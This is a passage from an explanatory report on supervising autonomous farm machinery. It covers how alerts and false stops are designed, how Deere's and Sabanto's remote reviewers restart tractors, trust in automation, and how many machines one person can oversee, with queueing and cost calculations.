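Nineteen of the 25 participants recommended vibration, partly because they found the warning sound harder to distinguish from background noise. The other six found sound less annoying. In a later experiment in Ezeagba's thesis, people without farming experience responded significantly faster to sound than to vibration, the reverse of the earlier result. Because the evidence is mixed, it is sensible to choose the warning to suit the setting, such as a vibrating wristband for someone driving a noisy machine or a loud phone ring for someone asleep.

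A supervisor has to understand a warning as well as notice it. Ezeagba tested understanding with 25 new participants, using one type of cue at a time. A green or red letter on screen showed whether the nozzle, boom or tank was normal. The sounds and vibrations spelled out the same letters in Morse code. Participants chose the right condition from a list of six in 145 of 150 cases with the on-screen letters, 130 with sound and 114 with vibration.

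This test put sound and vibration at a disadvantage, because decoding Morse is much harder than reading a letter. A spoken message such as "nozzle blocked" might have done as well as the screen. Still, the result shows that a farm shouldn't expect people to remember what different patterns of beeps or buzzes mean. A safer design uses sound or vibration to make the supervisor look, and words or clear symbols to explain the problem.

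The on-screen warnings also had an advantage because everyone was already sitting in front of the screen. A supervisor in the workshop would not see a red letter on a monitor in the farmhouse.

### Faults are much rarer on a farm

These experiments used very frequent faults because a realistic rate would have left participants with almost nothing to do. The table compares the experiments with a machine that sends its supervisor one alert every two hours.

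| Setting | People (with farming experience) | Length of one trial | Faults or warnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panfilov | 17 (5) | 2 minutes | 150 to 180 |
| Nunoo | 20 (0) | 10 minutes | 48 |
| Ezeagba, single cues | 25 (11) | 7 minutes | About 50 |
| Example farm | One supervisor | A working day | 0.5 |

Alerts on the example farm are about a hundred times rarer than the faults in the 2025 video experiment. People watch differently when they expect a fault within the next minute than when they have seen none for hours. The experiment's comparisons between displays may still hold on a farm, but its detection rates, such as 94% in a ten-minute trial, probably won't hold over a season.

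Professional operators may learn more from a glance at a boom than the participants, who lacked their experience, but the professionals may also be more confident in a wrong first impression. In the 2017 experiment, the five people with farming experience scored slightly lower than the other twelve, but the difference was not significant and the group was too small to settle the question. All the film was recorded in advance, so the participants never saw video delayed by a weak connection.

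Panfilov looked for signs of fatigue and found none, as scores were slightly better in the second session than in the first. But each session contained only about 24 minutes of watching, faults were constant, and there was a break between sessions, so the result is very little evidence about fatigue in someone supervising a planter until midnight.

Research on sustained attention is a better guide to what happens over longer periods. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. The double jumps came about 24 times an hour, nearly 50 times as often as the alerts on the example farm.

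A supervisor's job should therefore not depend on continuous watching. Automatic alerts remove much of the need for it, but they cause a different problem when most of them are false.

### Why only one alert in a hundred matters

As in the earlier example of the tractor and the birds, false stops can outnumber real ones by 100 to 1. That happens if a machine meets one real hazard in 200 hours of work and makes a false stop every 2 hours:

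share of alerts that matter = real alerts ÷ (real alerts + false alerts) = 1 ÷ (1 + 100) ≈ 1%

Detecting more of the real hazards makes the machine safer but hardly changes this share. The calculation already assumes that the machine detects every hazard. Only a large reduction in false stops makes a typical alert much more likely to be real:

| Time between false stops | False stops in 200 hours | Alerts that matter |
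|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 100 | 1 in 101 |
| 10 hours | 20 | 1 in 21 |
| 50 hours | 4 | 1 in 5 |
| 200 hours | 1 | 1 in 2 |

After sixty false alerts in a row caused by birds, the supervisor may expect another bird and see one even when the hazard is real. This is a bigger problem than the time spent checking them. At 30 seconds each, a hundred false alerts take 50 minutes out of 200 hours.

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured how expectations of this kind affect searching by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

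A supervisor who behaved the same way would dismiss about three in ten real hazards, even with a picture of the hazard on the screen. The real figure may well be lower, because a person standing in an open field is easier to spot than a tool in a cluttered picture. But someone lying in stubble at night could be as hard to see as the tool.

Sorting the alerts can help even if the number of false stops stays the same. Suppose the machine puts 90 of the 100 false stops into a lower rank as probable birds or dust, and 95% of real hazards into the upper rank. The upper rank then contains about 11 alerts in 200 hours, almost 9% of them real. Wolfe's volunteers missed 16% of targets when targets appeared at a similar rate, one in ten. If the supervisor also missed 16% of the real hazards in the upper rank, and dismissed every one in the lower rank, the total missed would still fall from 30% to about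 20%.

These percentages are only illustrative, and a real hazard would still appear in the lower rank about once in 4,000 hours. A supervisor can spend less time on those alerts but still has to look at them. Before relying on the ranking, a farm should ask the manufacturer how often the machine has given an alert about a person the lower rank.

### What an alert should contain

The best basis for ranking alerts is what happens if nobody acts. Ezeagba used a similar idea in an experiment with three levels of urgency, each tied to a time for action. A small drop in flow through a nozzle could wait until the next refill, uneven flow meant stopping at the end of the pass, and a completely blocked nozzle meant stopping at once. An autonomous sprayer should make that last stop by itself, so its alerts need slightly different ranks:

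| Rank | What waiting could cause | Example | How the alert arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | Injury or spreading damage | Stop for a possible person; smoke from the engine | Sound and vibration until someone answers |
| Act soon | Lost working time | Stop for an empty tank or a blocked nozzle | One sound, and a message that stays on the screen |
| Act at the next visit | Nothing yet | Slightly reduced flow through one nozzle | A silent entry in a list |

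Only a few kinds of events must trigger the highest-priority warning. If every empty tank sets off the same alarm as a possible person, the supervisor will soon learn that the alarm usually means an empty tank.

The message should name the problem so that the supervisor doesn't have to work it out from a reading. In the 2017 experiment, each nozzle's icon changed from a green circle to a red square when the nozzle was blocked. With no video on, the volunteers identified 97% of blocked nozzles but only 85% of the faults on the small dials, where they had to notice the position of a needle. Changing both the shape and the colour also helps people who have trouble telling red from green.

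The supervisor also needs to know what the machine has already done. "Obstacle error" doesn't show whether the sprayer has stopped or is still releasing chemical. A better message would be: "Stopped at 14:32 in Field 6, near the east gate. Possible person 8 metres ahead. Nozzles closed, engine running." The word "possible" shows that the machine could be wrong and that someone has to check.

The alert should also include the evidence. For an obstacle, this means the picture that caused the stop, with the object outlined, next to a current view labelled with its age. The current view alone could be misleading, because if a child has walked from the front of the sprayer to its side, the live forward camera shows an empty field and only the earlier picture shows the child. A still picture is also easier to send over a weak link than video. For a blocked nozzle, the evidence could be its flow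 beside that of its neighbours, with a button to open the boom camera.

The alert should identify a dirty camera or a missing picture, because the supervisor might otherwise mistake a blank view for a clear field.

A farm can test its display by filling the sprayer with clean water, closing a nozzle without telling the supervisor when, and timing how long the supervisor takes to notice and identify the fault. For hazards too rare or dangerous to stage, supervision software could use a method from airport security, where X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a harmless bag and notify the screener afterwards that it was a test. The software could likewise occasionally show a recorded stop with a person in the picture, provided the test never delays a real alert. The supervisor would see such pictures more often, and the farm would learn how many the supervisor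 misses.

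## Answering a stop: who looks, who decides and who restarts the machine

Once an alert has made someone look, that person has to decide whether the machine may move again. The procedure is much the same on most systems:

1. The machine holds its safe state.
2. It sends pictures, its position and the reason for the stop.
3. A person works out what caused the stop.
4. That person restarts the machine on the same line, sends it around the obstacle, or arranges for someone to go to the field.

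If nobody answers a stop, the machine stays where it is. In most places a slow answer only delays the work, but a wrong one could kill somebody.

### Why restarting is the most dangerous decision

Normally, the machine can stop by itself when the supervisor overlooks something. But to clear a stop as false, the supervisor has to make the machine ignore what it detected, or it would stop again at once. If the supervisor has mistaken a person lying in the stubble for a shadow, the machine's obstacle detection no longer protects that person.

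It is also hard to stop the machine in time after a mistaken restart. If a person is 5 metres ahead and the tractor accelerates gently, at 0.5 m/s², it reaches them in about 4.5 seconds. The delay budget allowed five seconds for a supervisor to notice a hazard and stop the machine.

Sending the machine around an obstacle carries the same risk. A tractor that avoids a rock drives over ground that was not on its route, and a 69-foot cultivator reaches more than 10 metres to each side. Whoever approves the detour has to check all of that ground as well as the rock.

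### Deere's image reviewers from 2022 to 2026

When Deere launched its driverless tractor in 2022, several people independently reviewed the images from a stop before the farmer was notified, as Gaurav Bansal of Deere's Blue River subsidiary explained in Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022). If they all agreed that the stop was false, they restarted the tractor, and the process took about 23 seconds. If there was an object, the farmer got a notification and could either steer the tractor around it, leaving a small patch unworked, or come and move the object.

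Slashdot's *John Deere's Self-Driving Tractor Lets Farmers Leave the Cab -- and the Field* describes the reviewers as outside contractors in what was essentially a call centre. In 2023 Deere bought SparkAI, a New York company whose review service it had used for a few years. *John Deere acquires SparkAI's human-in-the-loop tech* (Crowe, 2023) describes how the service worked. When the tractor's software was unsure, it sent images to several trained specialists, and SparkAI combined their answers with its own software's results. The specialists supplied a missing detail, such as whether a dark strip was a ditch or a shadow, but never drove the tractor. The tractor's software used that detail to choose an action.

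After the purchase, Deere's Joe Liefer told Miller that the company could clear a false stop and restart the tractor without notifying the farmer at the time. The farmer would get a report of the stops at the end of the job.

By January 2026 the procedure depended more on the cause of the stop. Tyler Zima of RDO Equipment, a Deere dealer, described it to Kramer (2026) in *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage*. If the tractor stops for dust, it restarts by itself once the air clears. If it stops for an object it can't drive over, it sends five pictures to Blue River, which decides whether the tractor may go around the object or an operator has to step in. If it detects a person or a vehicle, someone has to return to the field.

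People at Deere's subsidiary were therefore still reviewing stops, but Zima didn't mention a panel that has to agree or a time of 23 seconds. The interview is also unclear about who decides. Zima said that Blue River approves a detour, but Kramer, who works for the same dealer, summed it up as the farmer choosing on a phone. A buyer should get a written answer about who decides, and ask again after major software updates, because Deere has said it plans to automate parts of the human review.

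### How much a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each wrongly clear 2% of real hazards and make their mistakes independently, both will clear the same hazard 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004). That is 4 hazards in 10,000, compared with 200 for a single reviewer.

Reviewers who look at the same picture are unlikely to be that independent. Suppose 1% of real hazards look harmless to everyone, perhaps because dust hides the person, and each reviewer independently misses about another 1%. Each still misses 2% in total, but the second reviewer now helps much less:

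| Real hazards wrongly cleared, per 10,000 | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 200 | 4 | Fewer than 1 |
| Half of the mistakes come from misleading pictures | 200 | 101 | 100 |

When the pictures are misleading, two reviewers together miss about 25 times as many hazards as multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest. Adding a third reviewer helps very little, and a better picture would help more.

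Nearly all the stops reviewers see are for birds and dust, so two reviewers looking at the same picture can both expect a false alarm. To make their judgements more independent, the second reviewer should see a different camera's view or a later picture, and should not see the first reviewer's answer. An answer of "can't tell" should count as a refusal to restart the machine.

Requiring agreement sends more false stops to the farmer. If each reviewer mistakes 5% of false stops for real ones, two independent reviewers together pass on almost 10% of them, which is worth accepting for the time saved. In the earlier example of 100 false stops and one real hazard in 200 hours, the farmer would get about 11 alerts, one of them real, instead of 101. At 23 seconds each, the reviews would take less than 40 minutes in total. A busy farmer who took half an hour to answer each of the 100 false stops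 would leave the tractor standing for 50 hours.

### Sabanto's remote operators

Sabanto, whose kit drives Pottinger's tractor, also has staff who respond to stops on the farmer's behalf, but their job is much broader. In Sabanto's *The First Virtual Field Operator (vFO)*, its founder, Craig Rupp, describes spending weeks with customers who missed calls and ignored notifications while they dealt with one crisis after another. In early summer 2024 the company created the job of virtual field operator, someone who runs farmers' tractors from its office in Ames, Iowa.

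The operator gets the day's plan from each farmer by text message, starts the tractors, monitors them and moves them between fields. The first person in the job had spent nearly 20 years in benefits administration, according to Sabanto's *Employee Spotlight*. By October 2024 she was watching about 12 machines on five farms, as The Western Producer's *Sabanto adds more compatible models* (2024) reported, and the farmers were still responsible for trips to the field.

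The operator also does some troubleshooting. Fleet Maintenance's *Autonomous tractors usher in new operators, technicians* (2024) gives an example from Sabanto's job advertisement, in which a tractor gets stuck in a wet spot and pauses, and the operator marks the spot for it to avoid.

Deere's reviewers answer a narrow question about a few pictures, perhaps from a field they have never seen. Sabanto's operator has worked with the farm since the morning and can text the farmer to ask whether anyone is in the field. But a single operator has no one to give a second opinion, and customers pay Sabanto to keep the tractors running.

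### Sabanto's rules for a remote restart

When a Sabanto tractor stopped for an obstacle, someone used to have to go to the field. Sabanto's *Obstacle Detection Override* describes a feature, still in testing, that lets a person restart the tractor from a phone or computer. The button to continue stays disabled until the person has live video from the front camera running. Under the instructions, the person must not restart the tractor if the object is still in the path, the view is unclear or there is any doubt about safety.

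When the person confirms, the system saves pictures from all working cameras and logs who made the decision. It then ignores existing detections for 60 seconds, and the person has to keep watching for at least that long. At 10 km/h, a tractor covers about 167 metres in that time. The word "existing" suggests the tractor would still stop for someone new, but a farm should have the dealer confirm this before using the feature.

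Requiring a check of only the front camera is a weakness, because someone who has left its view may be standing beside the planter. The system saves the other cameras' pictures only after the person overseeing the machine has confirmed, so they are more useful for a later investigation than for the decision to restart.

Night makes the decision harder. Sabanto's *Computer Vision* states that camera-based detection switches off from 30 minutes before sunset to 30 minutes after sunrise. The tractor also has two infrared sensors on the front, according to *Error*, Sabanto's help page on obstacle stops. But a supervisor who relies on dark video has little to check the sensors' readings against.

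The two companies allow different things after a stop:

| Cause of the stop | Deere, as Zima described it | Sabanto |
|---|---|---|
| Dust or bad weather | The tractor restarts by itself after dust clears | A person may restart it after checking live video |
| Object in the path | Blue River reviews pictures and may approve a detour | A person draws a new route around the object |
| Person or vehicle | Someone returns to the field | A person may restart it remotely once the path is clear |

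Deere's rule for people is the safer one, given the front camera's limited view.

A Sabanto tractor can restart without anyone's approval after some other faults. Sabanto's *Auto Resume* lists a lost position correction, a lost mobile connection and a steering malfunction, each of which must clear within 15 seconds. Otherwise, the system notifies the operator and waits. The limit is sensible because the longer a tractor stands still, the more likely it is that someone has walked up to see what is wrong. A steering fault that keeps coming back still needs a mechanic, even if it clears by itself each time.

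Sabanto's *Audio, Visual & Lighting (AVL) Package* describes an optional kit that sounds an alarm and flashes a light for seven seconds before the tractor moves. Someone walking briskly can cover about 10 metres in that time, but the warning doesn't help anyone who is unconscious or trapped under the implement. The light goes out once the tractor has fully paused, to show that it is safe to approach. However, a broken light is also off, and the system doesn't monitor each light separately, so nobody should rely on the light alone.

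### Over-trust and under-trust

False stops can lead supervisors to rely on a machine more than its record justifies (over-trust) or less than it justifies (under-trust). One supervisor might start pressing "continue" without looking at the picture, while another might get tired of the interruptions and put a driver back in the cab.

Zima told Kramer that RDO's test tractors ran so little in 2024, and stopped for so many things, that he would not have predicted seven customers using the system a year later. Fewer unnecessary stops helped bring about that change. DTN reported that farmers can also reduce these stops by changing the direction they work, because debris blowing across the field in a side wind can stop Deere's tractor.

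One serious failure can have a similar effect to months of false stops. Deere's Julian Sanchez conceded to Miller, in *Autonomous John Deere Tractor*, that the company was asking farmers for "a tremendous amount of trust", because poor work would affect their crops and livelihood. A farmer who finds 30 badly worked acres in the morning may park the machine for the season, even if the cause was one loose cable.

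Trust can also grow quickly. In 2025, one of RDO's customers left his tractor tilling, saw that it was still running after about an hour, and went to his daughter's volleyball game in town. He checked on it from time to time, and it ran for three or four hours. This wasn't reckless, because the tractor would have stopped and waited if it had met a person, but clearing that stop on a small screen during the game would have been dangerous.

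Outside reviewers spare the farmer many false alerts, but they also hide how often the machine makes mistakes. A farmer who hears only about real obstacles may conclude that mistakes are rare. Deere's end-of-job report can correct that impression if the farmer reads it and checks some of the stops against the pictures.

### What two experiments found about trust and timing

Two recent experiments examined how supervisors' trust changes and when they step in. Both used simulated robots, and neither involved farm machines.

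Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise a group of robots searching for survivors. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect people better. They also did subtractions on the side and reported whenever their trust rose or fell. The researchers then fitted an equation to the reports:

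next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + G

Performance is how fast the robots have recently found survivors, compared with a benchmark based on their longer-term rate. A, B and G have one set of values for good periods and another for bad ones. The closer A is to 1, the more slowly trust moves to a new level.

The researchers called 59.2% of participants ambivalent because their trust changed at about the same speed in good and bad spells. Another 32.6% were pessimistic, meaning they lost trust quickly and regained it slowly. The fitted values imply that their trust adjusted about four times as fast in bad spells as in good ones. The remaining 8% or so were optimistic, meaning they gained trust quickly and lost it slowly.

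These shares match 29, 16 and 4 people, a total of 49, so the grouping seems to leave out two participants. The equation for the pessimistic group also has a negative B, which oddly means that better performance within a spell slightly lowers trust. The exact shares therefore deserve little weight, but the differences between people are plausible. After the same failure, one supervisor might be too willing to restart the machine and another might stop using it, so a farm should give both the same written rules.

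In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with some robotics knowledge and 5 experienced operators. Each watched a robot explore four tunnels and could step in once per tunnel by choosing a point for it to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much more ground the robot covered.

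Novices stepped in earlier, often as soon as the robot stalled, while the two more experienced groups gave it time to recover. The robot performed better with help from either of those groups than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel the robot did better without human help. Even so, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators' 6.8 and well above the middle group's 4.2.

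The study had only five experienced operators, and 19 of the 27 participants gave confidence ratings. Its main analysis treated all 108 interventions as independent, although each person contributed four. A farm still shouldn't let people restart machines just because they feel confident. Before letting them restart machines, it could show them recorded stops, some with a real hazard, and check their answers.

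Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help, and a farm machine does something similar when it stops and sends an alert. In the tunnels, though, people chose when to interrupt a robot that was still working. Restarting a farm machine too early after an obstacle stop is much more dangerous than interrupting a working robot too early.

### Rules for restarting

Before restarting a machine remotely, the supervisor should see the picture that caused the stop and current views, no more than about ten seconds old, of all the ground that the machine and implement will cross. The supervisor should also be able to explain any difference between the earlier picture and the current views. For example, if a dog was in front of the tractor, seeing it trot away across the next field explains why it is no longer there, but if the dog is out of sight, it may be under the planter.

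Someone should go to the field if:

- the machine stopped for a person or a vehicle;
- nobody can identify the object;
- a camera view is missing, dirty or too dark to judge;
- the machine may have hit something;
- it has stopped twice in the same place without a clear cause;
- someone may be working on or near it.

Whoever walks up to the machine should first block remote restarts, and nobody else should be able to remove the block. Sabanto advises waiting 15 to 30 seconds before approaching a paused tractor, in case it restarts by itself. According to Kramer, Deere's app offers to begin autonomous work only when the person is about 150 feet (46 metres) away.

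The record of each stop should include the original picture, the views the supervisor checked, the time, who made the decision, what that person thought the object was, and what happened next. Records should also cover stops that ended in a visit, because a visit often reveals whether the first judgement was right. A second person should periodically judge a sample of the cleared stops without knowing the first answer.

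Responsibility is harder to assign when the reviewer and the farmer are different people. Suppose a planter stops at two in the morning for a tall weed. An employee sees the stopped planter and walks over to check the seed. A reviewer in another state correctly identifies the weed and restarts the planter just as the employee reaches it from behind. The reviewer and the employee don't know about each other, and the farmer is asleep.

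The farm and the company should therefore agree in writing on who answers for what:

- The person who clears a stop answers for judging the pictures and for refusing when they are unclear.
- The company that employs the reviewers answers for their training, their workload and the quality of what they see.
- The farm answers for what the pictures can't show, such as an employee on the way to the machine.

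Sabanto's override instructions already state that whoever restarts the tractor accepts responsibility for the restart. That is fair only if the person had the information and time to refuse. The agreement should also state which stops the reviewers must escalate and how soon the farmer learns about a restart. In the example, the employee needed a way to block remote restarts before entering the field, and the reviewer needed to see that the block was on.

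## Working out how many machines one person can supervise

At stage 5, one person supervises several machines. How many that person can handle depends mainly on how often each machine needs help and how long the help takes. A supervisor who is clearing straw from a stopped planter can't also attend to a sprayer that stops five miles away.

### An upper limit from robot research

Researchers who study how people control robots use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from the time a robot can work without attention and the effort of dealing with it. For a farm machine, the formula becomes:

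fan-out = (running time between stops + handling time) ÷ handling time

*Handling time* is the time a person needs to deal with one stop, including any travel to the machine.

Suppose each machine runs for 120 minutes between stops. If every stop needs a 30-minute field visit, the limit is (120 + 30) ÷ 30 = 5 machines. The supervisor spends half an hour on each in turn, and by the time the fifth is working again, the first is due to stop. If the supervisor can resolve every stop remotely in 6 minutes, the limit rises to (120 + 6) ÷ 6 = 21 machines.

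Most farms will have a mixture of stops that need a visit and stops that can be fixed remotely. If a quarter need a visit, the average handling time is 12 minutes and one person can supervise at most 11 machines. That is just over half the number they could supervise if every stop could be fixed remotely.

Cutting the handling time raises the limit as much as making the machine more reliable. In the first example, either doubling the running time to 240 minutes or halving the visit to 15 minutes gives a limit of 9 machines. Waiting at the field edge instead of in the farm office may be an easy way to halve the visit.

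The formula can also mislead. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can go longer without attention just because it moves more slowly. A tractor at half speed may meet half as many obstacles per hour, which would raise its fan-out without increasing the area worked. Very short handling times also produce unrealistic limits. Deere's 23-second image reviews would give a limit of more than 300 tractors, but several people did those reviews, and the farmer handled the field visits.

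### How to measure the two times

Running time should end when the work falls below an acceptable standard, even if the machine keeps moving. While Pottinger's planter was placing seed at the wrong depth, a log that records only stops would have counted that time as successful running time.

People also step in before a machine needs them. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured how long simulated robots could run if nobody touched them, but users left the robots alone for less time than that. Users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and often gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. Olsen and Wood got better results by measuring the time from one command until the robot stopped making progress or received another command.

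Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on how many robots one person can supervise, and the number supervised in practice falls further below that limit as the supervisor's estimate becomes less accurate. In their experiment, the two most common older formulas both overestimated how many robots a person could supervise.

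The effect could be large. At first, Pottinger left each tractor alone for only five minutes at a time. Someone who did the same and took a minute over each check could supervise at most six machines, even if none of them ever stopped.

Handling time is also easy to underestimate. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: working out which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving the problem, and giving the command. A farm that starts timing when the supervisor opens the camera view misses much of the first two. Those parts also tend to take longer with more machines, so a handling time measured with one tractor will be too short for six.

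### Why five machines are too many

The basic formula works only if stops arrive one at a time and the supervisor responds immediately. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list three assumptions behind it that cannot hold: no vehicle ever has to queue, the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs attention, and the operator always attends to the right vehicle. They describe a revised formula that adds two kinds of waiting:

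fan-out = 1 + running time ÷ (handling time + wait in the queue + wait before anyone notices)

For the machine that runs for 120 minutes and needs a 6-minute remote fix, the limit falls from 21 machines to 7 if it waits an average of 4 minutes because the supervisor is busy and another 10 because the supervisor hasn't noticed the alert. Most of that loss comes from unnoticed alerts, which a louder phone might prevent.

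Using simulated drones, Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including waiting times lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. The reduction was still 36% in a highly automated system where operators dealt only with exceptions. That system is the closer match for a farm supervisor who relies on alerts, though drones on a military-style mission have tighter deadlines than a cultivator.

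Queues form even when the supervisor notices every stop immediately. The table uses a standard queueing calculation for machines that run for 120 minutes and need a 30-minute visit on average. It assumes that stops occur at random and that some visits take much longer than others.

| Machines | Supervisor's time spent on stops | Average wait before the supervisor starts on a stop | Machines running at any moment, on average |
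|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 minutes | 0.8 |
| 2 | 38% | 6 minutes | 1.5 |
| 3 | 55% | 14 minutes | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 24 minutes | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 37 minutes | 3.2 |
| 6 | 88% | 54 minutes | 3.5 |

At the theoretical limit of five machines, four should be running at any moment. When stops are random, an average of 3.2 are running, and each stopped machine waits longer for the supervisor than the visit takes. The fifth machine adds less than half a machine's worth of work, and a sixth would add a third of a machine's worth. Three is a more sensible number here, unless the machines are cheap enough to leave idle.

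The same calculation gives better results for remote fixes. With 21 machines and a 6-minute fix, the average wait is 19 minutes, but with ten machines it is about 4 minutes.

A supervisor may also respond more slowly when busy. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, found that the busier operators were, the longer vehicles waited because of lapses in attention. The table doesn't account for this, so its figures for five and six machines are probably optimistic. A queue also pressures the supervisor to restart each machine without checking it carefully.

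Adding more machines can stop helping for reasons unrelated to the supervisor. Olsen and Goodrich use the term task saturation for when the job has no use for more robots or the robots get in each other's way. Six planters sharing one seed tender would soon reach that point. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's simulated search, the benefit levelled off at about eight robots per person. It adds that this number probably depends heavily on the task, so a farm can't use it to work out how many tractors it can run.

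### Stops that come together, and travel between fields

Assuming that machines stop at random is fairly generous, because rain, a dusty wind, a lost correction signal or a phone network failure can stop every machine on the farm at once. If five machines stop together and each needs a 30-minute visit, the last one waits two hours and the average wait is an hour.

Starting five identical sprayers together with full tanks can create the same problem, since they will all run dry at about the same time. It still makes sense to combine refuelling, refilling and maintenance for each machine, as Pottinger did, but to stagger these stops across machines.

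Long visits also cause delays in a mixed system. Suppose a supervisor has 11 machines, the limit when a quarter of the stops need a visit. During one 30-minute visit, about two of the other ten will probably stop. If the supervisor can't safely respond by phone while standing beside the first machine, those two will wait a long time for quick remote fixes.

Someone also has to move the machines from field to field. *Optimal use of agricultural robot in arable crop rotation* (Ørum, Tamirat and colleagues, 2023), a case study of a 200-hectare Dutch farm, allows 30 minutes to move a robot, since it may have to go on a trailer, and 6 minutes to move a tractor. The farm's fields average 10 hectares. A robot that covers 1.5 hectares an hour finishes one in just under seven hours, so moving it takes about 4.5 minutes of someone's time per hour of work. That is almost as much as the 5 minutes an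 hour the study allows for remote supervision in its basic case. On a farm with small, scattered fields, a calculation that leaves out moves could show twice as many machines per person as one person can really handle.

Before adding a second machine, a farm should spend a few weeks logging every stop, refill, move and check on the first, including the time from each alert until the machine is working again. Averaging remote fixes and visits separately is more useful than combining them. Repeating the calculation with the worst day in the log also helps, because a stopped machine costs the most on the busiest days of planting.

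### From a peat bog to U.S. Sugar

The idea of one person supervising several tractors is more than twenty years old. *A System for Semi-Autonomous Tractor Operations*, from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a fleet of tractors, though the researchers had built only one. A person teaches the routes by driving them, and each tractor stops for an obstacle until it receives advice.

Johnson, Naffin and colleagues (2009) later tested a real team in *Development and Implementation of a Team of Robotic Tractors*, with one team leader using a remote display to command three tractors that harvested peat moss. The system completed more than 100 test missions in a working bog in one season, including three full tests with the people who would use it. Because the tractors had to follow a set harvesting order, they also needed coordination software, which independent machines in separate fields do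 not need.

Orchards were another early candidate because their rows are regular and mowing and spraying are repetitive. Carnegie Mellon's robotics engineering centre worked with John Deere on driverless tractors that grove staff monitored remotely, according to NREC's *Specialty Crop Automation*. In a Florida citrus grove, researchers tested a mowing tractor intended for a system in which one person supervises several vehicles and steps in when one needs help. But FreeWave Technologies' *Florida Orchard Deploys Autonomous Tractor For Precision Agriculture Research* describes the tractor as still working without other vehicles, so the trial couldn't show how many one person could manage.

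Companies now sell supervision of several machines, but they rarely publish how many machines each person supervises. According to Autonomous Solutions' *U.S. Sugar Customer Success Story*, U.S. Sugar runs driverless tractors around the clock in South Florida after an 18-month pilot, with a single command station. Its fleet has five tractors, and the plan is for one operator to oversee several at once. The company doesn't say how many people refuel and repair the tractors, a number that matters just as much. Carbon Robotics (2025) has its own staff watch customers' tractors and deal with problems as they arise, but it doesn't state how many tractors each person watches.

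The clearest commercial figure still comes from Sabanto, where one remote operator was watching about 12 machines on five farms in October 2024. One person can keep up with 12 machines only if each needs no more than 5 minutes of attention an hour, even if no two need help at once. That is plausible only because the farmers made the field visits. Counting one person on call at each farm, six people looked after about 12 machines, or two each, though the farmers spent most of their time on other work.

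*Tools that pay* (Fruit Growers News, 2026) reports that Okanagan Specialty Fruits, an apple grower with 1,250 acres in Washington State, gave one worker the job of refilling the sprayers on its five autonomous tractors. This cut idle time from 45 minutes to 15 for every 80 minutes of spraying. If the worker is busy throughout each stop, the fan-out formula gives a limit of just under three sprayers before the change and just over six after it. The daily area per tractor rose from between 16 and 20 acres to 24, roughly the increase expected from the shorter stops. The article doesn't mention how many people supervise the tractors, so these limits apply only to refilling.

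A farm comparing offers should therefore ask how many machines there are per person, counting everyone who watches, refills, moves and repairs them.

### What supervision costs on a British farm

Fan-out measures how many machines a person can handle at most, but not how much supervision is worth paying for. Economists have studied this with data from Hands Free Hectare, a project at Harper Adams University in England that grew wheat and barley using conventional machines converted to run without drivers.

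They scaled the results up to a whole farm with a *linear programme*, a calculation that finds the most profitable plan within fixed limits. In its simplest form:

maximise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …, while a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … ≤ b for every resource

Each x is the amount of one activity, such as hectares of wheat sown in a given month. Each c is that activity's return per hectare after variable costs. Each a is how much of a resource, such as land, labour or machine time, the activity uses per hectare, and b is how much of that resource the farm has. Extra supervision raises the labour needed per hectare, so the farm has to hire more people, grow less, or choose different machines.

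Lowenberg-DeBoer, Behrendt and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons to be learned in adoption of autonomous equipment for field crops*, ran the programme for farms of 66 to 500 hectares, with supervision taking 10%, 50% and 100% of the machines' field time. At 100%, which some on-site supervision rules require, small and medium farms lost almost all of the gain from autonomy. Wheat cost more to grow than with ordinary tractors on the 66-hectare farm, but about £11 a ton less on the 500-hectare farm.

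Large farms did better because the researchers assumed that one person supervises all the robots and that the robots all work at the same time. A farm with three robots then pays for only one supervisor, as a farm with one robot does. This assumption is reasonable for a rule that only requires someone to be present. If the robots stop often, though, the large farm would probably need a second person or lose working time, judging by the queueing table, and either would reduce its advantage.

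Fencing people out would be no cheaper. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues estimated that deer fencing costs about £9,070 for a 4-hectare field and £136,050 for the smallest farm, which would more than triple the farm's investment in crop production. Even the smallest farm could afford full supervision if lighter robots compacted the soil less and raised yields by 10%, but nobody had tested that yield gain in the field.

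### When more supervision pays for itself

In *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2022) used the same Hands Free Hectare programme to find how much supervision a farmer would choose if no law required any. They compared two baselines with four scenarios in which robots needed different amounts of human help, and looked for the point at which a farmer should switch from supervising remotely to staying in the field.

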